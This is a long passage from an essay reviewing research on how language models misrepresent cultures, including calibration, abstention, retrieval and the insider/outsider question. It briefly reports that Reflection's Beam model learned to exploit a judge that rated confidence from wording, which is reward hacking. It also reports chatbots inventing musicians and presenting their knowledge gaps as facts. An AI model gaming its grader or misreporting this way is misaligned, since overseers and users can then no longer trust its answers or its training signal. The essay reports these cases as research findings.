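Misrepresentations were more common when the place or language was more obscure. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation each than stories set in cities of over a million. Stories in the languages with the least text available, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many misrepresentations as stories in English.

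Outsiders' associations can grow stronger as models improve. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a way of speaking Dutch that mixes in words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Its name, which means "street language", comes from a linguist and not from its speakers. The models in the study associated Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, and the larger and newer ones did so more strongly.

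Dutch participants made the same association. It isn't an error in itself, since Straattaal did emerge among migrants and their neighbours, but a model is wrong to treat every speaker as a migrant. Oldenhof and colleagues wanted to compare speakers with non-speakers, but 21 of the 83 participants they kept answered differently before and after the experiment when asked whether they used Straattaal.

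### Knowing and writing

Bhagat and colleagues wanted to know whether the models made mistakes about India because they lacked the facts. They turned the readers' corrections into 1,683 questions, which GPT-4.1 drafted and people checked. For example, one reader objected that *pakhala*, a fermented rice dish, is not normally served at Odia wedding feasts. This became a question about which of three dishes is not normally served at these feasts.

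On average, the six models answered 76.9 per cent of the English questions correctly and 59.8 per cent of those in Indian languages. They did not do much worse on questions that came from their own stories. On the English questions drawn from their own mistakes, GPT-4.1 got 76 per cent right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78 per cent. Part of the fault therefore lies in how models write rather than in what they know, since a model would put a dish on the wedding table in a story and then, when asked, correctly identify it as out of place.

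The scores probably overstate the models' knowledge. A question about which dish doesn't belong reveals that one of them doesn't, a hint the model didn't have when it wrote the story. Lucky guesses also raise the scores. About 43 per cent of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28 per cent of those in Indian languages, so the format may explain part of the gap between the languages. Even after a generous allowance for these effects, lack of knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain the errors in the English stories. It explains more of the errors in Indian languages, where Aya correctly answered only 37 per cent of the questions drawn from its own mistakes.

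This is awkward for people who want models to answer plainly and state their confidence. Developers usually measure calibration by asking separate questions, but a story or long description contains dozens of claims that nobody asked about and for which the model stated no confidence. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on questions about Odia weddings and still wrongly include *pakhala* in the meal when it writes a story about one.

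Developers can also use this finding. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that a model might ask the user for more detail, offer several versions or decline. It might also turn its own draft into questions, answer them and correct the draft. This check could catch the mistake about *pakhala*, but it would be less likely to catch the repeated mentions of jasmine, since each one may be true.

### What an answer leaves out

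A description without errors can still mislead by what it omits. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) looked for two kinds of erasure, simplification and omission.

To study simplification, Qadri and colleagues had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and paid people to mark the themes. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were Western, while nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities most often described in terms of the economy were African or Asian. The researchers compare this with older Western writing that presented the global north as the home of civilisation and the south as a place to develop. Descriptions of African cities still mentioned culture about 21 per cent of the time and the economy about 20 per cent, but they mentioned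 culture less often than descriptions of cities elsewhere.

To test for omission, they collected 280 answers to requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions never came up, including Melanesia, where Codrington worked, and all of West, East and Central Africa. South Asia came up mostly when the traveller was interested in spirituality, and the recommendation was usually Varanasi. But every recommendation in Northern Europe was London, which suggests that the model was partly just naming famous places.

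It isn't obvious how often a model ought to recommend Melanesia. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, point out that any claim of erasure depends on a comparison with something better, and that researchers often leave the comparison vague. They would have researchers specify six things:

- the target, meaning who or what is missing;
- the text or other output in which it is missing;
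- the social or historical pattern that the output should not repeat;
- the knowledge that the output could reasonably be expected to reflect;
- an alternative output that would repeat the pattern less;
- how the actual output gives the target less emphasis than the alternative would.

If a model recommended regions in proportion to their population, West Africa should have appeared in at least a dozen of the 280 answers, since roughly one person in twenty lives there. Its absence is striking. Melanesia has so few people that it would be expected less than once, so its absence proves nothing by this standard. Someone who thinks every region should be recommended sometimes would choose a different standard.

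The definition of erasure can also cover Nuer writers whom a model never read. Liu and colleagues allow for this case because users may expect a general question-answering system to reflect knowledge in languages that its training text left out. The definition also separates erasure from refusal. If a model leaves out a Pitjantjatjara ceremony because the community restricts it, the alternative would be to publish the secret, which would repeat the old pattern more than the omission does.

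### Brazil's musicians

In *Que Brasil a IA conhece?* (3 December 2026), Franco reported that AI tools get things wrong about Brazil's Indigenous peoples and mentioned a chatbot that had mistaken an artist for a musician. The report appears to draw on Silva's *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais* (2025), a study for the Brazilian non-profit Instituto Alana in which Meta AI named the visual artist Daiara Tukano when asked for Indigenous musicians.

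Silva tested seven chatbots in September and October 2025, including ChatGPT, Gemini and two Brazilian services. Silva asked each one five times for a list of musicians, one from every Brazilian state, for a school lesson. About 77 per cent of the answers contained at least one error. The figure rose to 87 per cent when Silva asked for Black musicians and 98 per cent for Indigenous ones.

A long list is likely to contain a mistake even if each entry is usually right. Brazil has 26 states and a federal district, and a chatbot with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each of the 27 entries right would still make a mistake in three lists out of four. But Silva also divided the answers by region, which made the lists much shorter, and still found errors in 71 to 83 per cent of the regional lists of Indigenous musicians.

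Some of what Silva counted as errors might be good behaviour. When asked for musicians in general, the chatbots never claimed to find nobody for most of a region. Instituto Alana's *IA na escola, racismo algorítmico e o que a lei diz* (2026) reports that when asked for Indigenous artists, they made that claim in 29 per cent of answers for both the North and the South, and 26 per cent for the Northeast. A chatbot that doesn't know an Indigenous musician from Amapá should say so instead of inventing one. Meta AI came close when it replied that it had not found one. Amazônia IA replied that not every state has recognised Indigenous artists, presenting a gap in its knowledge as a fact about Brazil.

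The chatbots also drew on very few people. Silva asked them for lesson plans on careers that included a Brazilian professional as an example. Across 35 answers, they named 23 different people when Silva left ethnicity open, 20 when the example had to be Black and only eight when it had to be Indigenous. When asked for mathematical objects from Indigenous history for a Brazilian classroom, Grok offered the *quipu*, the knotted cords of the Inca. The *quipu* is real, but the Inca were not from Brazil, so this is the same kind of substitution that Sherbert feared with Algonquin and Cree stories.

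### A patient who expected tea

In *Working with ChatGPT*, Holliday (2026), who studies intercultural communication, had the free version of ChatGPT write an ethnographic description of a British doctor seeing an Iranian woman with a persistent cough. The doctor's questions caused her "a flicker of unease". In Iran, according to the passage, she might have been offered "tea and gentle small talk" first. A shortage of insider sources can hardly be the whole explanation for this description, since Iran has tens of millions of people and an enormous written literature.

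Holliday had once seen a doctor in Iran about a cough, and in his experience Iranian women and doctors were always direct. He traced the tea to a theory in his own field that people from "collectivist" Eastern cultures avoid directness, and traced that theory to the Orientalism that Said described. If he is right, the outsider source was probably a modern textbook rather than a Victorian traveller's account. Some Iranian patients may well have been given tea, however, and this is one man's judgement of one passage.

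The style bothered Holliday as well. An observer in the room might notice a flicker of unease, but ChatGPT had seen nobody. It wrote with what Clifford called experiential authority without having had the experience. Holliday's request for an ethnographic description more or less required this, but a reader who met the passage elsewhere would have no way of knowing that.

When Holliday challenged the passage, ChatGPT agreed that parts of it could reflect an Orientalist framing. It suggested that the patient might have been anxious, unfamiliar with British healthcare, or struggling with the language. On another occasion, Holliday asked why it had drawn a village with a mosque as an exotic postcard, and it replied that its default was to "Comply first, Explain later if challenged".

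These explanations are weak evidence of why the model wrote what it wrote, however perceptive they sound. It had no record of its reasons. It generated the explanation the same way it had generated the scene, from text that includes many critiques of Orientalism, and it was replying to someone who clearly thought the scene was biased. If a model admits bias about as readily when a passage is fair as when it is biased, the admission shouldn't change how likely a reader thinks it is that the passage is biased. Someone could test this by challenging the model in the same tone about a passage that Iranian readers had approved.

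The alternative explanations are more informative. ChatGPT first wrote the explanation about Iran, yet it could list several ordinary reasons for a patient to be uneasy once Holliday asked. Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern with the Indian stories.

### Small communities and old books

Most of these tests concern large groups. Wang and colleagues studied Americans, who have written a great deal about themselves, and the Indian languages in *TALES* have millions of speakers. These studies don't measure what a model writes about a people of a few hundred who have published almost nothing. The usual methods would be hard to apply to such a small group. Wang and colleagues needed 100 members for each identity, which would be a third of a community of 300, and some communities would have good reason to refuse to take part.

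There is reason to expect worse results for such a community. Outsiders write nearly all the text that names it, and the Indian stories had more errors when they were set in smaller places. The errors may also differ in kind. The public has no stock image like filter coffee for a people it has never heard of, so a model may produce fewer clichés about them and more details borrowed from their neighbours, like the *quipu*. This is a guess that members of such communities would need to check.

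For many small communities, the best a model can do is to read the old ethnographies well. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, tested this with 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, read each passage and recorded which of 121 features it described, such as dancing, initiation or pain. For 115 of the features, the researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of recorded features that are really there) with recall (the share of real features that the model records):

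*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A perfect score is 1. If a ritual has 10 of the features and a model records 20, of which six are right, its precision is 0.3, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.4. The average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, so the best models did about as well as the one in this example.

The models did best on features an ethnographer would state outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or whether people danced, and the better models scored above 0.6 on these. Scores fell below 0.3 on features a reader has to infer, such as how distressed the participants were. This division between practice and interpretation also limits models' calibration.

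These scores are somewhat uncertain because the answer key for most features was a single expert's reading, and the two people who read every passage for six further features often disagreed. The best model matched the human level of agreement on whether people danced together. People tended to miss things that were there, while most models more often recorded things that were not. The models also agreed with one another much less than the two people did, so taking a vote among several models would be of limited help.

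The result matters for attribution and retrieval because both assume that a model can report what a document contains. A model that looks up *Nuer Religion* and cites it correctly may still attribute to Evans-Pritchard a feeling he never described. Web access did not solve the problem, since Perplexity Sonar, the only model that could search while it read, did no better than the rest.

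## Can models tell when their cultural knowledge is thin?

A model that misreads an ethnography does less harm if it warns users that it may be wrong. All three views depend on such warnings to some extent. The usefulness of a plain answer depends on the confidence attached to it, and a model that names its sources has to notice when it is unsure who made a claim. A model can avoid passing off a Cree story as Algonquin only if it recognises that it doesn't know an Algonquin one.

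### Three ways to score confidence

Researchers estimate a model's confidence in an answer either by asking it for a percentage or by reading the probability it assigned to the answer's words. After marking the answers, they can calculate several measures, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent and 90 to 100 per cent, and compare the two within each bin:

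*expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × gap between accuracy and average confidence in the bin)*

If a model claims 90 per cent confidence in each of ten answers and six are right, its error is 0.3, or 30 points, where zero is a perfect score.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random confidence would score 0.5 on average. Suppose a model gives two right answers with 90 and 60 per cent confidence and a wrong one with 70. Only one of the two right answers ranks above the wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

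Coverage at a fixed error rate is the largest share of questions a model can answer, starting with those it is surest of, while keeping its error rate within that limit. If a model answers 100 questions, gets four of its 40 most confident answers wrong, and would exceed a 10 per cent error rate with any more answers included, its coverage at that rate is 40 per cent.

Imagine three models that each answer ten questions about Nuer customs and get six right.

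| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| B | 99% for the six right answers, 95% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 | 60% |
| C | 90% for one wrong answer, 80% for the six right ones, 20% for the other three | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a developer decide which answers to trust. Model B is very overconfident, yet a developer who noticed the pattern could have it answer only when its confidence exceeded 97 per cent, and it would then make no mistakes. Model C ranks its answers fairly well, but the answer it gives with the most confidence is wrong, so even the best confidence cutoff leaves one mistake in seven answers. A developer who aimed only for calibration, as the plain view might suggest, could end up with model A.

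### Local questions in eleven languages

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, including Chinese, Thai, Russian and Malay. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources instead of translating English ones, and each has a single short answer. One Malay question asks how many final strikes of the *taliwi* gong mourners give for a man and for a woman at funerals of the Murut Kolor, a people of Borneo.

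Most of the models were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when they reported more than 90 per cent confidence. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, with an error of 34.1 points. That is still large, equivalent to reporting 90 per cent confidence and being right 56 per cent of the time. The error was 39.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got the most questions right, and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), an earlier set of Korean questions, produced errors of 61 to 71 points in smaller models, which often reported nearly 100 per cent confidence in wrong answers.

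The way Chen and colleagues chose their questions probably makes the models look more overconfident than they are. They tried each question on three models, and reviewers could revise or replace those the models often got right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 900 are right. If reviewers then drop two-thirds of the questions it got right, 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones remain. Its accuracy falls to 75 per cent, and it looks overconfident by 15 points. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. To bring accuracy down to 50 per cent, reviewers would have to drop eight in nine of the questions the model got right.

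The instructions may also have raised the models' confidence. Chen and colleagues told each model that it was a cultural expert with "encyclopedic knowledge", but also told it to recognise its blind spots.

### Language or local knowledge

A model may struggle with a question about Thai funerals because it reads Thai badly or because it knows little about Thai funerals. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tried to separate these explanations using Marathi, a major language of western India. Translating English trivia questions into Marathi raised calibration error from 0.195 to 0.205 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.071 to 0.122 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The errors were much larger, 0.421 and 0.378, on 201 questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, fell to 0.521 and 0.558, barely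 better than chance.

Those figures are for confidence the models stated before answering. When Kale asked again afterward, the errors on the local questions were lower, at 0.287 and 0.255. A chatbot might therefore give better warnings if it drafted its answer and then judged it.

Local knowledge seems to matter more than language here, but the local questions may be hard for other reasons. One asks which city a regional politician was touring in 2023. A question about a minor American politician's travels might be just as hard, and Kale acknowledges that the two sets differ in more than locality. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu, 2026) provides better evidence, because its test draws on indigenous Nigerian sources and native speakers checked it. Most models showed a severe lack of cultural knowledge even in English, and switching to Igbo mainly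 made their language worse.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, studied the opposite case, in which the language changes but the culture stays the same. The main test uses school and university exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. Elementary mathematics questions in Wolof test how well a model reads Wolof, but show very little about what it knows of Wolof weddings. The seven models in the main comparison were also fairly small open models, so the results may not apply to the leading chatbots.

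These models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and their AUROC was 0.60 compared with 0.82. Grimbly also calculated that a model could answer, on average, 7.6 per cent of the African-language questions without exceeding the error rate it had when it answered everything in English. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered 50.8 per cent, so poor ranking and low accuracy each caused about half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

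Grimbly fitted a correction to the confidence scores for each model and language. This cut the calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not improve coverage, which stayed at about 7.5 per cent because the correction lowered the scores without changing their order. A developer who reported only the calibration error could have presented the correction as a solution.

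The reason for the worse ranking is less clear. Confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions in any language, and on the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54. When Grimbly compared the answers in African languages with enough of the hardest English questions to make accuracy equal, the gap almost disappeared. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models still got the African versions wrong more often. The models may be worse at judging their answers in these languages, or the questions may be harder for them, but either way their confidence is a less reliable guide for a Wolof speaker.

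### When not answering is better

A model that is unsure can decline to answer, and the results from *MSQA* can be used to work out when this is worthwhile. GPT-5.5 was right on 55.1 per cent of the questions, wrong on 43.2 per cent and noncommittal on 1.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 39.5 per cent, wrong on 21.7 per cent and noncommittal on 38.8 per cent. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a noncommittal one is worth nothing, and a wrong one costs *c* points. The average scores are:

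*GPT-5.5: 0.551 − 0.432c*

*Claude Opus 4.7: 0.395 − 0.217c*

The scores are equal when *c* is 0.156 ÷ 0.215, or about 0.73. If the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than that, GPT-5.5 does better, and if it is larger, Claude Opus 4.7 does. A mistake may matter little to a novelist who wants local colour, but a lot to the nurse ordering a patient's meal. If the penalty is twice the value of a right answer, both models score below zero, and the nurse would be better off with a model that never answered.

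Knowing more is better still. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 67.9 per cent of the questions and wrong on 29.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 would overtake it only if a wrong answer cost about 3.6 times what a right one was worth, and by then both would score far below zero. (Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers, but people agreed with 98 per cent of its decisions in a sample of 600.)

Abstaining helps most when a model skips the questions it would have got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version of the model, was noncommittal on only 17.8 per cent of the questions. Opus 4.7 gave 12.4 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.6 and 8.6 points fewer right ones. If the two versions would otherwise have given the same answers, about 59 per cent of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with about 41 per cent if the model had skipped questions at random. The abstentions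 were therefore somewhat selective, but they also replaced many right answers.

They also seem to have fallen very unevenly across languages. Chen and colleagues don't report abstentions by language, but they do report a combined score, which works out as:

*score = 2 × right answers ÷ (questions asked + questions attempted)*

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 67.3 in Portuguese, but only 30.8 in Russian, 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. It must have been noncommittal on many questions in the last three languages, although Chen and colleagues treat the lowest scores as gaps in its cultural coverage. If it had attempted every question in those three, the scores would mean about 276 wrong answers, but it gave only about 231 in all eleven languages. If it abstained at one rate in those three languages and at another in the other eight, the published totals imply that it attempted only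 about one in eight questions in the three and five in six in the others.

Thin knowledge doesn't explain this pattern well. Opus 4.6 had scored 59.0 in Russian, 51.0 in Thai and 43.9 in Chinese, all higher than its scores in Japanese and Malay. The noncommittal category includes incomplete answers, so a technical fault may have been involved. Whatever the cause, a Thai speaker asking about Thai customs would usually have got no answer, while a French speaker asking about French customs would usually have got one. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting abstention rates separately for different kinds of problem, which would have made this pattern visible at once.

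### Teaching a model to abstain

Developers can train models to decline when they are likely to be wrong. The company Reflection did this with its first open-weight model, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. During training, a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. This is the same as setting *c* to 1 in the comparison above.

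Reflection had first tried a five-level ranking, in the same order as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. It dropped the ranking because a second model judged confidence from the wording of the answers, and Beam learned to exploit that. OpenAI's ranking may describe good behaviour sensibly and still be difficult to use as a training target.

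The training made Beam give fewer wrong answers but not more right ones. Before training, when Beam had more time to reason, it gave wrong answers to 41 per cent of the questions it had declined with less time, and the training reduced this to 12 per cent.

The penalty for wrong answers has to be chosen carefully. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested a very small model on problems with numerical answers and identified a critical penalty, below which the model kept answering almost everything. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99 per cent of the problems, including every one it had previously solved eight times out of eight. A fixed penalty also suits only one kind of user, while people with different tolerances for error, such as a novelist and a nurse, use the same chatbot. As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, adapting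 such a model to a different tolerance generally means retraining it or choosing another model.

An easier option is to state in the prompt how answers will be scored. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) first tried asking models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini answered only 29 per cent of a set of questions about obscure facts, and a small Llama model answered almost none. They had more success with a prompt that asked for a confidence score, set out principles of honesty, and announced one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 per cent of the questions, keeping 81 per cent of the answers it would have got right and withholding 64 per cent of those it would have got wrong.

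Under those payoffs, a model should answer only when it is at least 70 per cent likely to be right. But GPT-5 mini was right on only about 65 per cent of the questions it answered, so it must have answered many it should have skipped. A model can follow a threshold properly only if its confidence is accurate.

Newer models abstain much better on general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests them in fields such as law, health and business, and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered partially. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4 per cent. But a model can get a low rate while knowing very little, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B came third with 8 per cent.

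Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model gave wrong answers to about 12 per cent of the questions, which is more than half of those it didn't answer correctly.

If Gemini 4 Carbon declined as reliably on questions about Murut funerals, most of the overconfidence that Chen and colleagues measured would disappear. Kale's results are a reason for caution, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was well calibrated on English trivia but badly on Marathi news. All of these tests also use standalone questions, and Bhagat and colleagues found that a model can answer such questions correctly and still misuse the facts in a story.

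### Looking the answer up

Retrieval could supply the missing knowledge, which training a model to abstain can't do, but how well it works depends heavily on what the searched sources contain. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested a small model on multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture, based on 5,848 articles from Spanish Wikipedia. The model got 60 per cent right unaided and 93 per cent when it could search the same articles. The collection contained every answer, and the model could rule out wrong options.

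Chen and colleagues had much less success with an ordinary web search. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite improved by only four to five percentage points, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5 per cent, partly because many of the facts appear only in local sources that search engines index poorly. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages. Models also failed to recognise or use relevant evidence when the search found it. The experiment used only one search system, and a better one might help more, particularly if it searched libraries and archives in the local language.

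Even a successful search may return what outsiders usually say. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), web search raised scores on multiple-choice questions about culture, but people did not rate the resulting answers as more culturally aware. Web search also did poorly on a test of avoiding stereotypes, probably because a search for a stereotype tends to find pages that repeat it. A model that looks up whether a Melanesian village had idols may find several travellers' reports of them and become more confident.

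### When the answer key is wrong

Every measure in this section compares a model's answers with an answer key, so the results depend on where the key came from. Poulenard and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures Latin American culture "as Wikipedia records it". Reflection generated its training questions from web pages. Chen and colleagues used encyclopaedias, including Wikipedia and Britannica, as well as academic papers, official documents, dictionaries and local websites.

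Some mistakes in an answer key are easy to find. Chen and colleagues print an example question about when Brazil was raised to the status of a united kingdom with Portugal, and they give the reference answer as 1916 instead of 1815. This may be only a misprint, and anyone could catch it by checking a history of Brazil. A mistake is much harder to detect when all the books share it.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about a small community, and its answer key comes from outsiders' books that are wrong on 15 of them. A model trained on those books matches the key on 90 questions, including those 15, and reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero when measured against the key, but only 75 of its answers are correct, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

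Suppose a second model was also trained on replies by members of the community, and it corrects all 15 mistakes. It is right 90 times and its stated confidence is also 90 per cent, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the test scores it at 75, which makes it look overconfident. A developer who chose between the models using this test would pick the wrong one, and a developer who used it for training would push the second model towards the outsiders' mistakes.

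AUROC and coverage have the same weakness because they rely on the same answer key. Checking each answer against another source, as Chen and colleagues did, helps only if that source didn't copy the first. Their native-speaking reviewers could catch errors that foreign books repeat about the reviewers' own customs. However, the reviewers for the question about the *taliwi* gong had to be fluent in Malay and familiar with the culture, but didn't have to be Murut.

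## Who counts as an insider, and what if insiders and outsiders disagree?

A developer could hire Murut reviewers to check the question about the *taliwi* gong, but would still have to choose which ones. A man who plays the gong at funerals and a student who left for the city at twelve may both be Murut, and they may well disagree about how many times to strike it for the dead. Anyone who wants a model to put a community's own accounts first has to specify which members' accounts count.

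In *Insiders and Outsiders*, Merton (1972) described two opposite doctrines. According to the Insider doctrine, members of a group have unique or privileged access to some kinds of knowledge, which outsiders can never get because of their social position. According to the Outsider doctrine, outsiders see more clearly because they are detached. Merton's main example was the call at the time for a "black social science", but he thought people made similar claims about sex, age, religion and nationality. He expected such claims to become more common when social conflict deepened.

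Merton objected that nobody belongs to only one group. One woman might be black, a Baptist, a lawyer and a grandmother, and sociologists call all the positions she holds her status set. If only black people can understand black people, by the same reasoning only black women can understand black women, and only black Baptist women can understand black Baptist women. Each step leaves fewer people entitled to speak. Merton concluded that any doctrine based on a single membership was unstable and inadequate. He still thought membership had some value, and he ended by discussing how insiders and outsiders produce knowledge through exchange.

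If Merton is right, a developer can't label a document "insider" once and for all. A Nuer pastor is an insider on Nuer churches, but he may know about cattle sacrifice only from his grandfather's stories or from Evans-Pritchard.

### A line that moves

Merton's argument still allows someone to be firmly inside one group and outside another. Narayan (1993) argued in *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?* that even this is too simple, because the same person can change from insider to outsider within a day.

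Other anthropologists called Narayan a "native" anthropologist of India, although her mother was German-American. In Nasik, her father's home town, old men knew her as Ramji Mistri's granddaughter, and she felt proud of her local roots. When she visited a barber there to discuss religious stories, she was uncomfortably aware that her class had given her chances he never had. The holy man who told the stories once asked whether she was recording them "to do a business", and at that moment she was just another academic. Villagers in Kangra, in the Himalayan foothills, introduced her variously as a local woman, a city dweller from Bombay or, at weddings, a guest who had come all the way from America with her camera.

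Because a reader might attribute all this to her mixed background, Narayan also discussed M. N. Srinivas, a Brahman from a southern Indian family who studied a village in the region where his ancestors had lived. Srinivas had grown up in a city and been educated at Oxford. The village headman told him off for shaving after his ritual bath instead of before it. Villagers liked him but conspired to keep him from learning about incidents involving sex, money and vendettas. His teacher Radcliffe-Brown had nevertheless credited him, as an Indian, with an understanding of Indian thought that a European would need many years to acquire.

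Outsiders can also come closer to being insiders. Paul Stoller, an American, kept returning to the Songhay of Niger, and his teacher there told him that to understand the Songhay he would have to grow old with them. Narayan asked why anthropologists shouldn't treat such a person as a partial insider. Her own childhood in Nasik also supports Geertz's point about ideas that members never need to describe. She knew better than to touch the Brahman cook while he served food, but she could not have said anything about "purity and pollution".

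She wanted anthropologists to say how they were placed in relation to the people they wrote about, and whether those people could answer back. This information is more useful to a model than the label "insider" or "outsider". With it, the model would know that Srinivas was a Brahman who stayed close to the headman, which matters if the question is about poorer villagers.

### Who gets heard

Even if a developer could settle who counts as an insider, its model would still learn mainly from insiders who publish, and they are seldom typical. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Táíwò describes a phone call in which a journalist offered him her notes for a story she had dropped because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor on his way to tenure, and he had not grown up in the sort of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had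 in mind. He thought that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

Táíwò's parents entered the United States under an immigration law that favoured skilled workers. That background helped him get into advanced classes at school and then into university. He compares about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who hold advanced degrees with 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. Someone who defers to "a Nigerian voice" in an American seminar will almost certainly hear from the first group. Táíwò calls the general problem elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control the resources and political agenda meant for the whole group.

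Suppose 10 per cent of a community's members publish, and 80 per cent of those who publish think young people should choose their own spouses, but only 30 per cent of the rest agree. A model that relied on the published members could conclude that 80 per cent of the community holds this view, when only 35 per cent does.

*share of the community that agrees = (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.35*

A model that prioritized the community's published accounts would report that a large majority holds a view that about a third of members hold, even though every document it used came from an insider. More documents by the same sort of people would increase the model's confidence in the wrong figure.

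Táíwò accepts standpoint epistemology, the theory that people usually cite when they defer, but objects to the etiquette that people have built on it. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) traces the theory to Marxism and the women's liberation movement. Adherents of the theory hold that knowledge depends on social position, that marginalised people are better placed to gain some kinds of it, and that researchers should take this into account.

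Standpoint theorists can reply that they never endorsed this etiquette. Many of them hold that people achieve a standpoint by examining their position together, rather than getting one automatically by being born into a group. Táíwò himself cites the philosopher Sandra Harding, who argued that the theory demands more rigour from researchers. On this reading, a model should seek out what people in a particular position were able to observe, and then check it.

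*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) describes what Black domestic workers in the United States saw during years inside white households. They had a view of their employers that neither their own husbands nor the employers had, and they learned that white people's standing owed little to superior intellect or character. They also knew that they would never belong to these families, however affectionately the families wrote about them.

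This strong reply is awkward for anyone who thinks insider sources should always come first. The servants were outsiders to the wealthy white families they worked for. A model that prioritized the families' own memoirs would read a great deal about beloved nurses but might miss what the nurses thought. A model following standpoint theory would look for the nurses' accounts, while one that deferred to insiders would trust the memoirs.

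Táíwò's preferred alternative also involves finding things out. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, changed its water source, and within a month residents were reporting discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. State officials insisted it was safe. Residents then handed out sampling kits and, working with scientists who had laboratories, showed that the official lead figures were wrong. The residents knew something was wrong before the experts admitted it, but they needed tests to prove it was lead. Choosing a spokesman by race would not have helped, since the emergency manager who oversaw the change was African-American, like many of the people whose water it contaminated.

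### Was Captain Cook a god?

The best-known dispute over who may interpret another people's past concerns Captain James Cook. He first reached the Hawaiian islands in January 1778 and returned that November. Early in 1779 he stayed at Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawai‘i, where priests received him with great ceremony. He left, made an unplanned return on 11 February, and tried to take the king, Kalani‘ōpu‘u, hostage after someone stole a boat. Hawaiians killed him on 14 February.

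The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians received Captain Cook as a form of Lono, their god of peace and fertility. Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist at Princeton, replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that Europeans invented the story of Cook as a god, and that Hawaiians treated him as a chief who bore the name Lono. Sahlins answered with another book in 1995. *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins* (Borofsky, 1997) compared their arguments with the journals of the voyage and printed replies from both men.

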